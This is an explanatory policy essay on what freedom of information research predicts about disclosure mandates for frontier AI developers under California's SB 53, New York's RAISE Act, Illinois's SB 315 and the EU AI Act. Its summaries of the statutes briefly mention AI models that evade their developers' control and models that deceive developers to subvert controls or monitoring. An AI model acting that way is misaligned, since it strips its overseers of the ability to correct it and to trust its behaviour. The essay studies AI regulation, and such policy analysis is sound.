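# What freedom of information research predicts about mandated transparency for frontier AI developers

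## Freedom of information laws and the new disclosure laws for AI developers

A freedom of information (FOI) law gives anyone a right to request records that public bodies hold, subject to exceptions. Sweden adopted the first in 1766. The United States passed its federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 1966, and all fifty American states and more than 120 countries now have such laws. Researchers have spent decades studying how often officials release what people ask for, what they hold back, and whether they write differently when they know outsiders may read their files.

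Since 2025, a newer group of laws has required private companies to disclose information. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to describe how they manage the risk that a model contributes to a disaster. These laws are disclosure mandates, which create a legal duty to publish information, or to file it with an authority, without waiting for a request. The oldest of the three state laws has been in force for less than a year, so there is little evidence yet of its effects. The long record of FOI laws offers a basis for predicting whether the mandates will give outsiders real insight or only produce strategic compliance.

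Real insight here means information that lets an outsider check a developer's claim or revise an estimate of risk. Suppose a developer commits to adding safeguards once a model can answer 60% of the questions on a named test of virus-handling knowledge. It later reports that its new model answered 71% and lists the safeguards it added. An independent biologist can look up the test, judge whether 60% was a sensible threshold, and see whether the company kept its commitment.

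Strategic compliance means meeting the wording of a disclosure duty while withholding what would let outsiders judge the discloser. For example, a developer required to describe its approach could write that it applies proportionate safeguards wherever testing indicates elevated capability, without naming a test or a score. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that California's law would even allow a large company to write that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That admission would at least inform the public, but a vague statement is more likely and harder to object to.

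### How a freedom of information request works

The federal FOIA is a fair guide to the steps in a request, since most FOI laws follow a similar order. Suppose a reporter wants to read the agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models before their release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that CAISI has such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

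The reporter writes to the agency and describes the records well enough for staff to find them, but doesn't have to give a reason for the request. The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, and ten more in unusual circumstances, though many agencies take far longer.

Staff next search their files, databases and mailboxes. The duty covers only records that already exist, so an agency need not write a new document or answer a question such as whether a given model is safe. Officials wrote most of the records for some other purpose, without the requester in mind, which is a large part of the records' value.

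A reviewer then checks the records against the Act's nine exemptions, which cover, among other things, classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and officials' internal deliberations. If a company supplied a record, the agency normally gives the company a chance to object to its release. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate out and mark each deletion with the exemption it relies on. The reporter gets everything requested (a full grant), some of it (a partial grant) or nothing (a refusal).

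A dissatisfied requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, and can then sue. The judge reviews the request afresh and may read the withheld pages in private, and the agency must justify what it withheld. Some countries offer a cheaper step before court. In the United Kingdom, for example, an Information Commissioner can order a public body to release a record.

### What changes when nobody asks

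An FOI requester can ask for the test results of one model in one month, and can file again if the answer raises a further question. Under a disclosure mandate, the legislature, rather than a requester, chooses the topics in advance, often years before anyone knows which facts will matter, and the company decides what to write about each one. California's law requires developers to publish a way for the public to contact them, but that provision doesn't require them to reply.

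Withholding is also easier to see under an FOI law, because it leaves a blacked-out line or an exemption number, and the requester has a right of appeal. When a developer leaves a fact out of a document it wrote for publication, readers see no mark they can challenge. California has borrowed part of the FOI method by requiring a developer that redacts a published document to describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. These requirements apply only to text the developer wrote and then removed, so they don't expose facts it left out from the start.

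Mandates still have advantages over FOI laws. They bind private companies, which most FOI laws do not cover. They give everyone the information at the same time, when a model is released and the information is useful. People also don't need to know that a record exists in order to see it, and finding that out is often the hardest part of an FOI request.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning any person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only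 to large developers.

The law's subject is narrower than AI safety in general. It concerns catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
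- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one conversation at a time, falls outside this definition however many it harms.

The first duty is to publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which a large developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. SB 53 lists ten topics for it, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, but the law sets no minimum, so the developer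 picks its own thresholds and safeguards. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

Under SB 53, the developer must also comply with the framework it wrote or face a civil penalty. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to take numbers out, because a precise promise creates legal exposure that a vague one does not.

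The second duty, which applies to every frontier developer, is to publish a transparency report before or when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can instead publish these items in a "system card", the industry's name for a similar document. Readers could learn the most from the results, but the statute requires only a summary of them.

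SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use. The law therefore requires no transparency report for a model that a company trains and uses only internally, however capable it is. But large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The office must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

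The last main duty is to report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The only kind of event that is reportable before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

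The report form is brief, with fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The public will see these events only in aggregate. *California's SB 53* (2026), a National Law Review guide for companies, explains that the Office of Emergency Services is to begin publishing anonymized annual summaries by January 1, 2027.

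### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law started out different from California's but ended up close to it. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses California's definition of a covered model in place of the original one, which applied to models whose training passed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing.

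New York's law still differs from California's in two ways that matter for disclosure. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the state may be able to specify what a useful report contains without passing another statute. It is unclear whether the department will use this power to demand detail, and this is probably the most important open question about the New York law.

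Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The act copies California's definitions and ten framework topics nearly word for word, but goes further. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states imposes. Developers must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies or track one company over time. They must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that it has occurred, so they cannot wait until their own investigation is complete.

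The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it does not require the framework or the audit until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The section on transparency reports contains no separate date, so it applies from 2027. During 2027, Illinois will therefore require summaries of assessments made under a framework it does not yet require. This should cause little trouble in practice, because California law already requires large developers to have a framework.

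The European Union relies much more on its regulator. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act; developers that don't sign it must show compliance another way. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They must publish only summarized versions, and only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) likewise contrasts California's reports, which go on a public website, with the comparable European disclosures, which go to regulators.

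The EU requires less public disclosure, but its rules' broader scope partly makes up for this. CSIS found that the European rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and more harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any American state law. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, is five days whether or not anyone has been injured, which closes the gap in the American definition.

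The table sets the three state laws beside the European rules and sorts the duties by who receives the information.

| Law | What the public can read | What goes only to an authority | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; transparency report for each new model; the state's anonymized annual incident summaries | Incident reports (15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life); summaries of internal-use risk, by default every three months | January 1, 2026; state summaries from January 1, 2027 |
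| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Framework; transparency report | Incident reports (72 hours); summaries of internal-use risk | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework; transparency report; redacted audit report with a summary; list of developers that have filed with the state | Incident reports (72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life); summaries of internal-use risk; annual statement of ownership and contacts | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
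| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training data; summarized framework and model report, where needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Full framework; full report on each model; serious-incident reports (2 to 15 days, by severity) | August 2, 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026; models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 |

The American laws require more public disclosure than the European code does. But in all four systems, officials receive the documents closest to raw evidence of danger, which are incident reports and anything describing a model the company has not released. The public gets material that the developer prepared knowing the public would read it.

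### The federal position

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that imposes comparable duties nationwide or overrides the state laws. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. On December 11 of that year, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The order rolled back or narrowed legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, but it did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

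An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that no federal agency can repeal one either. EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress could settle the matter, and the proposals before it would keep much of the content of the state laws. A bipartisan House draft of June 4, 2026, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would preempt state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The GW center describes the draft as an attempt to make the three states' regime federal. On July 23, Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin followed with the FRONTIER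 Act, H.R. 9925. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill includes uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

For now, the federal government learns about unreleased models through voluntary agreements. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which companies can give it access before release, alongside CAISI's testing agreements. Illinois has prepared for a federal law that leaves its own in place. The state will let developers comply by following federal rules it has designated, provided those rules are at least substantially equivalent to its own on incident reporting and audits, so a federal standard without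 audits would not qualify.

### Where the two kinds of law meet

Nobody can send a FOIA request to OpenAI or Anthropic, because FOI laws apply to public bodies. These laws can cover a company's information once a public body holds it. A report that a developer files with a state agency becomes a record of that agency, and anyone can request a copy under the state's public records law unless the legislature has exempted it. California and Illinois have both exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries.

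The Act exempts only some developer filings from freedom of information requests. From January 2027, every large developer operating in Illinois must file an annual statement naming its main owners. For a privately held company, that means everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or held one in the previous five years. The statement is not on the Act's list of exempt records, so a reporter can request it. The agency must justify any deletions under the ordinary exemptions, and the reporter can challenge them. The same agency could not release a report that a model had deceived its developer, because the Act exempts such reports outright.

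Freedom of information laws apply to the federal and European filings, but exemptions may prevent their release. CAISI's agreements and test results are federal records, so FOIA applies to them, and the obvious obstacle is the exemption for confidential commercial information. In the EU, a 2001 regulation gives citizens and residents a right to request documents that the Commission holds, including those sent by companies. The regulation in principle covers the full safety frameworks at the AI Office, but it has an exception for commercial interests, and the AI Act adds its own confidentiality duties.

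The agencies' own administrative records also remain open to requests in both California and Illinois, subject to the general exemptions. Those records include how many staff an agency has assigned to read incident reports, what guidance it has given developers, and the letter in which a developer announced that it would send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

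## How much a legal right to information delivers

Roughly one in ten FOIA requests leads to the release of everything the requester asked for, yet the federal government can truthfully report a release rate above 90%, because the two figures count different sets of requests. Both come from the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), which covers the 117 agencies subject to the Act in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025).

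### Three success rates from the same requests

Federal agencies processed 1,635,055 requests that year. They granted 9.54% in full and 37.74% in part, and denied 3.17% in full under the Act's exemptions. They found no records for another 29.73%. They closed the remaining fifth for procedural reasons, such as the request being a duplicate, going to the wrong agency, or being withdrawn.

Agencies fully granted 9.5% of all the requests they processed, and granted 47% at least in part. The Department of Justice calculates a success rate of 93.7% by excluding requests that ended before staff had to decide what to withhold, either because a search found nothing or for procedural reasons. That leaves 824,767 requests, and agencies released at least something in 772,999 of them.

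The 9.5% figure makes agencies look more secretive than they are, because a truthful reply that a record doesn't exist counts as a failure. The 93.7% figure is a fair measure of outright refusal, because staff seldom withhold all of a record once they have found and reviewed it. But it doesn't show how much requesters learn. Agencies count a 200-page report as a partial grant whether they delete one phone number or everything except the headings. Four-fifths of the 772,999 releases were partial. Agencies fully granted only 18.9% of the requests that reached a decision on exemptions.

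Judging the AI laws by counting documents would make the same problem worse. SB 53 obliges every large developer to publish a framework, so there is no equivalent of "no records", and the publication rate should be close to 100% from the start. A framework with only vague thresholds would count the same as one with a measurable threshold for every risk.

All three rates also exclude requests that agencies haven't closed. At the end of fiscal 2025, 339,671 requests were open past the legal deadline, 27% more than a year earlier. Agencies spent an average of 49 days on simple requests, up from 23 in fiscal 2015, and more than 100 days on a quarter of the complex ones. The statistics still count a record as a success if it arrives after the decision it concerns, when it may be of little use to a reporter.

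### Why full grants fell from 38% to 9.5%

Fifteen years earlier, complete answers were much more common. The Office of Information Policy's *Summary of Annual FOIA Reports for Fiscal Year 2010*, an earlier edition of the same federal summary, reports that agencies fully granted 38% of the requests they processed. *Transparency and Open Government* (Lemieux, Trapnell and colleagues, 2015) gives 35% for fiscal 2013. The share had fallen to 16% by fiscal 2023 and 12% by fiscal 2024, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*.

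| | Fiscal 2010 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests processed | 600,849 | 1,635,055 |
| Full grants | 227,227 (38%) | about 156,000 (9.5%) |
| Partial grants | 150,184 (25%) | about 617,000 (38%) |
| Full denials under exemptions | 29,872 (5%) | about 52,000 (3%) |
| No records found | 13% | 30% |
| Some or all released, among requests reviewed for exemptions | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| Homeland Security's share of requests received | 22% | 60% |

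Between 2010 and 2025, the share of reviewed FOIA requests that agencies granted in full fell from 56% to 19%. The Justice Department's preferred measure of FOIA's performance improved slightly over the same period, which shows that an official measure can hide a decline in how often requesters receive complete answers.

The growth in requests accounts for part of the fall in the share granted in full. Agencies processed 2.7 times as many requests in 2025 as in 2010, so even with the same number of full grants, the share would have dropped to 14%. The number of full grants held roughly steady from 2023 to 2024, at about 180,000, while agencies processed a third more requests. But in 2025 it fell to about 156,000, some 71,000 below the 2010 figure, which the growth in requests can't by itself explain.

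The nature of the extra requests also matters. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project notes that FOIA.gov has made filing easier and that some agencies report a rise in automated requests, particularly from partisan organizations. Requests generated in bulk may well be more likely to ask for records an agency doesn't hold. That would help explain why "no records" answers more than doubled as a share of the total, though the published totals can't confirm it.

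Staff shortages don't explain the decline in full grants well, because the number of full-time FOIA staff grew from about 4,100 in fiscal 2015 to 5,600 in fiscal 2024, while full grants became much rarer. The cuts came in 2025, when the number fell to about 4,800. They probably lengthened the queue more than they changed what reviewers decided, since blacking out parts of a page takes longer than releasing it whole.

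A better explanation is the growth in requests to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which rose from 130,098 in 2010 to more than a million in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. DHS received about four-fifths of the government-wide increase. Most DHS requesters want an immigration file, often their own or a client's. These files tend to contain other people's names and details of law-enforcement methods, which reviewers routinely delete. A request counts as a partial grant even if the requester receives nearly the whole file and everything needed for an immigration case. The federal average therefore reflects immigration files more than the policy memos and contracts that a journalist might request.

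DHS can't account for the whole decline, because the share of requests that other agencies granted in full also fell, from at least 31% in 2010 to at most 25% in 2025. The 2025 limit assumes that DHS granted nothing in full, so that the other agencies, which processed about 39% of all requests, made all 156,000 full grants. The 2010 limit follows from the official summary, which lists the departments that released records in full in more than 60% of the requests they reviewed. DHS is not on the list, so it made at most about 83,000 of that year's full grants, which leaves at least 144,000 for the 462,000 requests processed elsewhere. Other agencies may have become more secretive, or may receive more requests for records they don't have.

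### Official figures from other countries

Comparing countries is even harder. Lemieux and colleagues compiled official statistics from eight countries for 2011 to 2013. The share of processed requests granted in full was 35% in the United States, 43.6% in the United Kingdom, 71.6% in Brazil, 71.7% in Mexico, 85.5% in South Africa and 95.6% in Jordan.

Jordan's figures do not show that it had the most open government of the six. Only 15 Jordanian agencies reported figures, while activists put the number of public agencies at more than 120. Many of the requests went to the national statistics department and may not have been FOI requests. In South Africa, the number of agencies that reported fell from 185 to 108 in one year. The United States counts people's requests for their own files, which some other countries leave out. India and Thailand published no figures on how many requests they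 granted.

In each of these countries, agencies reported their own performance figures, and those with the worst records may have been the least likely to do so. Regulators of AI developers could avoid some of this problem by setting the reporting categories in advance and requiring every company to use them, which New York's rule-making power may allow.

To find out what a legal right to information adds, researchers have to send some requests that cite the law and some that don't, then compare the answers. Even perfect statistics on legal requests would not be enough, because a requester who received a record might have received it just as easily by asking informally.

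### What citing the law adds

Worthy, John and Vannoni, in *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, ran an experiment on English parish councils, the smallest units of local government, which often rely on a part-time clerk. In June 2015 they emailed 4,312 councils in the name of a campaign group called Making Parishes Better Places. Every email asked the council to send its organization chart (a list of councillors and their responsibilities) and to make the chart public. They presented half the emails, chosen at random, as freedom of information (FOI) requests and stated explicitly in the rest that the email was not an FOI request.

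Of the 2,152 councils that received the legal request, 438 (20.4%) replied, compared with 199 (9.2%) of the 2,160 that received the informal one. Citing the law more than doubled the chance of a reply. This effect did not clearly vary with a council's size or previous openness.

About four in five requests made under the law still failed. English councils must by law answer an FOI request within 20 working days, but most of the councils in the study had not answered after two months. Some of the emails probably went to dead addresses or spam folders, the researchers sent no reminders, and the clerks were short of time, so not every unanswered request was a refusal.

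A team that included two researchers from the English study repeated the experiment in the Netherlands in 2017. They wrote to every Dutch municipality by post, and 389 letters arrived. The team publicly registered its hypotheses and methods after it had begun collecting data but before it analyzed the results, which leaves less room to pick whichever test looks best afterwards. 89.2% of the municipalities answered the legal request and 64.6% the informal one. The gap was about 25 percentage points, compared with 11 in England.

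Dutch municipalities are much larger than English parishes and have staff who handle such requests regularly, which probably explains most of the difference in response rates. The informal English letter also said "this is not an FOI request", which some clerks may have read as permission to ignore it. The Dutch letter left that sentence out because Dutch officials can treat any request for information as a formal one. So the English experiment may overstate the effect of the law somewhat, and the Dutch one may understate it.

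### From silence to doing more than the law requires

Worthy and colleagues graded each response on a five-step scale because a simple response rate would count a reply with no information as a success. The Dutch team used the same scale.

| Step | What the council did | England, informal | England, FOI | Netherlands, informal | Netherlands, FOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Non-compliance | Did not reply | 90.8% | 79.7% | 35.4% | 10.8% |
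| 1: Lesser compliance | Replied without the information | 4.6% | 8.4% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| 2: Partial compliance | Gave a direct link or background information | 1.4% | 2.6% | 7.2% | 13.4% |
| 3: Full compliance | Sent the chart | 2.8% | 7.8% | 19.0% | 18.6% |
| 4: Concordance | Sent the chart and made it public, or promised to | 0.3% | 1.6% | 31.8% | 52.1% |

The researchers use "concordance" to mean doing more than the law requires, in line with its purpose. Neither country's FOI law required a council to publish the chart after sending it to the person who asked for it.

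In England, citing the law had a larger effect at each higher step of compliance. A legal request made a bare reply 1.8 times as likely as an informal request did, sending the chart 2.8 times as likely, and publishing it about five times as likely. In the Netherlands, the share of municipalities that reached the top step rose by 20 percentage points, while the share that stopped at sending the chart hardly changed. If disclosure laws only moved officials to the lowest step that keeps them out of trouble, citing the law would mainly have increased bare replies.

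Legal requests also did better among the Dutch municipalities that had no chart online beforehand, where 32.6% published one after a legal request and 12.3% after an informal one. This comparison leaves out municipalities that may have reached the top step only because they already had a chart online. It was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but the gap is large.

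There are reasons to be cautious about the top step. In England, only 34 councils that received the legal request and seven that received the informal one reached it. Both letters asked for publication, and some officials may have assumed that the law required that too. If so, they were following a mistaken reading of the law rather than showing enthusiasm for openness. The coders also counted promises to publish without checking whether councils kept them. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that officials always do the minimum. A legal request seems to remind at least some of them of a purpose they already accept.

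### Where silence costs nothing

An Italian experiment shows that citing the law can also have the opposite effect. In October 2020, Cicatiello, De Simone and colleagues (2024, *Response, awareness and requester identity in FOI law*) wrote to all 307 Italian municipalities with more than 30,000 inhabitants and asked how many identity cards each had issued in 2018. They randomly assigned each municipality a plain letter, one that cited the FOI law, one signed with a lawyer's title, or one with both the citation and the title.

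Across the country, about 60% of municipalities gave the full answer and 29% never replied. Municipalities gave full answers more often to the three letters that signaled legal knowledge than to the plain letter (62% against 51%), but they also failed to reply to those three more often (31% against 20%). Most of the nationwide effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

The averages combine two regions that responded in opposite ways. In the North, 77% of municipalities answered in full when the letter cited the law, compared with 44% for the plain letter. In the South, citing the law raised the share that did not reply from 16% to 48%. Each figure is based on only about 40 municipalities, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the difference in direction is clear.

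Cicatiello and colleagues trace the difference to corruption. Where their index indicated poor control of corruption, a letter that signaled legal knowledge made a reply less likely, and once they took this into account, being in the South no longer had a separate effect. They suggest that officials in these places see such a letter as the start of a dispute and prefer to wait it out. Officials risk little by waiting under Italian law, because no independent commissioner can order a release and a requester who goes to court waits about two years for a first decision.

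The Italian result suggests that a disclosure law can't rely on its wording alone. Officials who had reason to answer were open when a request cited the law, but those with little to lose ignored the same citation.

### What a request did for ration cards in Delhi

In India, a request for information changed how officials treated the person who made it. Peisakhin and Pinto (2010), in *Is transparency an effective anti‐corruption strategy?*, worked with about 100 residents of New Delhi slums who were entitled to ration cards for free or subsidized food. Officials often sat on such applications until someone paid them. The researchers divided the applicants into four groups:

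- one simply applied;
- one added a letter of support from a local nonprofit;
- one paid a middleman $20 to handle the application, bribe included;
- one applied and then used India's Right to Information Act to ask about the application's status and the average processing time.

Within a year, 94% of applicants who paid a bribe and 94% of those who filed an information request had their cards, compared with 21% of the others, according to *Using RTI Rivals Bribery in Fighting Bureaucracy* (2011), a freedominfo.org account of the research. The nonprofit's letters made almost no difference. The median wait was 82 days with a bribe and 120 with a request, a gap partly due to applicants filing their requests days or weeks after applying. A request cost 25 cents, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Shine a light*, while the bribe cost about two weeks' income for people who earned roughly $1.50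 a day.

Peisakhin then ran a similar test on voter registration that included middle-class applicants (*Transparency and Corruption*, 2012). Among applicants who filed an information request, the median wait was 164 days for the poor and 150 days for the middle class. Without a request or a bribe, the wait was more than 300 days. The law therefore gave slum dwellers nearly the same service as people with more money and status.

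The information itself, such as the average processing time, was almost useless in these experiments. The requests seem to have worked because they showed officials that someone was watching a particular file and could take the matter further. Lemieux and colleagues found that India was the only one of their eight countries to report any sanctions for breaking the law, and its information commission can impose them without going to court. Fear of a penalty is a plausible explanation, although Peisakhin and Pinto say their experiments can't establish the mechanism.

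This is the best experimental evidence that a right to information can bring people practical benefits, and it suggests that a disclosure duty might change conduct even when few people learn much from the disclosure. But the conditions were favorable: the groups were small, each applicant had a personal stake in one file, and the law already entitled applicants to what they wanted. An AI company's annual framework has no such applicant, so a developer that leaves something out will not hear from a particular person waiting for it.

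### Harmless records and awkward ones

The experiments in England, the Netherlands and Italy are seriously limited because the researchers deliberately asked for harmless information, such as a list of councillors or a count of identity cards. They did this to avoid burdening public bodies and to keep politics out of the results. They succeeded, but they also removed the main reason an official might have to resist, which is that the information could be embarrassing.

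Harmless requests also leave little room for strategic compliance. A council can't easily hide anything important while answering a request for a list of councillors. A developer could provide a risk assessment that leaves out important information, and the five-step scale would still count it as full compliance. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about whether a legal duty gets an answer, but very little about whether that answer is candid.

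A few studies have asked for more sensitive material. In 2019, political scientists wrote to council members in 1,392 municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, asking for every email the member had received in the past week. Half the letters cited the state's FOI law and its deadline, and said the sender had copied in a lawyer. This raised the share of municipalities that replied from about 40% to 49%, and the share that handed over the emails within 30 days from about 16% to 21%. When the request was for the chart, citing the law raised the share of Dutch municipalities that sent it by about 20 points. In England, where response rates were low throughout, the gain was about 6 points.

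The smaller American gain may mean that a legal right adds least where the information is sensitive, but it could also have other causes. A week's emails take longer to collect and check than a list of names, and the countries differ in many other ways. A proper test would randomly vary both how sensitive the requested information is and whether the request cites the law, within the same group of public bodies.

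Pressure seems to help with sensitive records. In a 2010 study that Cicatiello and colleagues review, David Cuillier asked 106 police agencies in Arizona for reports on their officers' use of force. An assertive letter brought a response from 67% of them and a friendly one from 49%. Cuillier also asked 219 school districts for the contracts of superintendents and football coaches. A threatening letter brought a response from 77% and a friendly one from 50%, but the friendly letter made officials more willing to do more than the law required. Pressure may therefore be the wrong approach with a body that is already inclined to help.

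Requesters with power over an agency's work can also get better responses. Worthy and colleagues describe an experiment in which David Lewis and Abby Wood sent 132 federal agencies one innocuous question and one potentially sensitive one under FOIA. The agencies were far more responsive when a congressional oversight committee asked similar questions.

### What this predicts for AI developers

If companies respond to legal duties roughly as public bodies do, the AI laws should bring disclosure from many companies that would not answer a voluntary request. The informal letters in these experiments resemble a researcher's questionnaire to an AI company, which the company can ignore without consequence. The evidence on concordance suggests that some companies will publish more than the laws require.

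The gain will depend on how much developers were already disclosing. Citing the law multiplied responses by 2.2 in England, where few councils answered an informal request, and by 1.4 in the Netherlands, where most did. Several of the largest AI developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them to. At first, the duty may do little more than make it harder for them to stop publishing. Most of the visible change should come from developers that had published nothing.

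Within each document, the gain should shrink as the information becomes more sensitive. A model's release date, supported languages and intended uses are comparable to the parish organization chart, and almost every developer will probably report them fully. Test results that suggest a model could help someone make a weapon are more like the council members' emails or the police reports. For these results, developers will most likely comply strategically, disclosing only part of the information, as public bodies do when they partly grant a request.

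The penalties also give developers a strong reason to publish a framework, because a missing one is easy to prove. It is much harder to prove that a summary is too thin when the statute requires only a summary. As in southern Italy, the people who must comply will notice which failures are penalized.

A regulator or researcher could test this prediction by scoring a developer's disclosure on each required topic separately, using a version of the five-step scale. A developer would score 0 if it left the topic out, 1 if it mentioned the topic without giving information, and 2 if it gave only background or a link. It would score 3 if it supplied what the statute asks for and 4 if it also added useful information the law doesn't require, such as the full test results behind a summary. The grader would have to judge the substance of each disclosure, since a vague paragraph can satisfy the statute's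 wording.

Grading by topic would also guard against a pattern that Cicatiello and colleagues found in 197 Mexican public bodies, where the response rate rose over time while the answers became slower and worse. If the prediction is right, developers will score 3 or 4 on release dates and intended uses and mostly 1 or 2 on dangerous capabilities. Equally high scores on dangerous capabilities would mean that the prediction is wrong and the laws are working better than the FOI evidence suggests.

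## Whether findings about governments apply to companies

All the evidence so far comes from public bodies, and the prediction for AI developers assumed that companies respond to a legal duty much as public bodies do. South Africa offers the closest test of that assumption because its access law also covers companies. Campaigners there have obtained records from companies about as often as from public bodies. Laws that require companies to publish information have had more mixed results. They work best when the law specifies which figures a company must report, and worst when the company decides what to report or whether the law applies to it.

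### Five differences between a developer and a public body

Unlike government agencies, AI developers have competitors who can use what they disclose. A rival could use a frank account of a model's weaknesses to win customers, and a detailed account of its safeguards to save months of work. Competition also gives companies a reason to publish good news. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) describes how the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, began scoring technology companies on privacy and free speech, and how high scorers such as Apple and WordPress publicized their results. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports, but new voluntary reporting by the major platforms then declined steeply. The profit motive should make developers worse than governments at disclosing awkward facts and somewhat better at disclosing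 flattering ones.

Officials also work for the public, and many accept that the public is entitled to see what they do. That probably helps explain why some English and Dutch councils published more than the law required. A company's directors answer mainly to shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but members of the public can't sue to enforce that purpose. Developers will therefore probably volunteer less information than governments do, although employees who joined a company because they worry about AI risk may push it to disclose more.

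Liability is probably a bigger obstacle. An agency that releases an embarrassing record usually faces only bad publicity. A company that admits its model failed a safety test may be giving evidence to people suing it for damages, to investors who say it misled them, and to other regulators. Liability is therefore likely to make developers' disclosure worse, especially about the facts the AI laws are meant to bring out.

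AI developers are easier to monitor than local governments because there are so few of them. The researchers in England wrote to more than 4,000 parish councils, and nobody could have monitored them all. Only a few companies train models large enough to fall under the AI laws, so a regulator can read every framework and a reporter can notice when one is missing. Developers should therefore be better than councils at publishing on time. But incidents are hard to anonymize when so few companies could have had them, which gives California a reason to keep its annual summaries vague.

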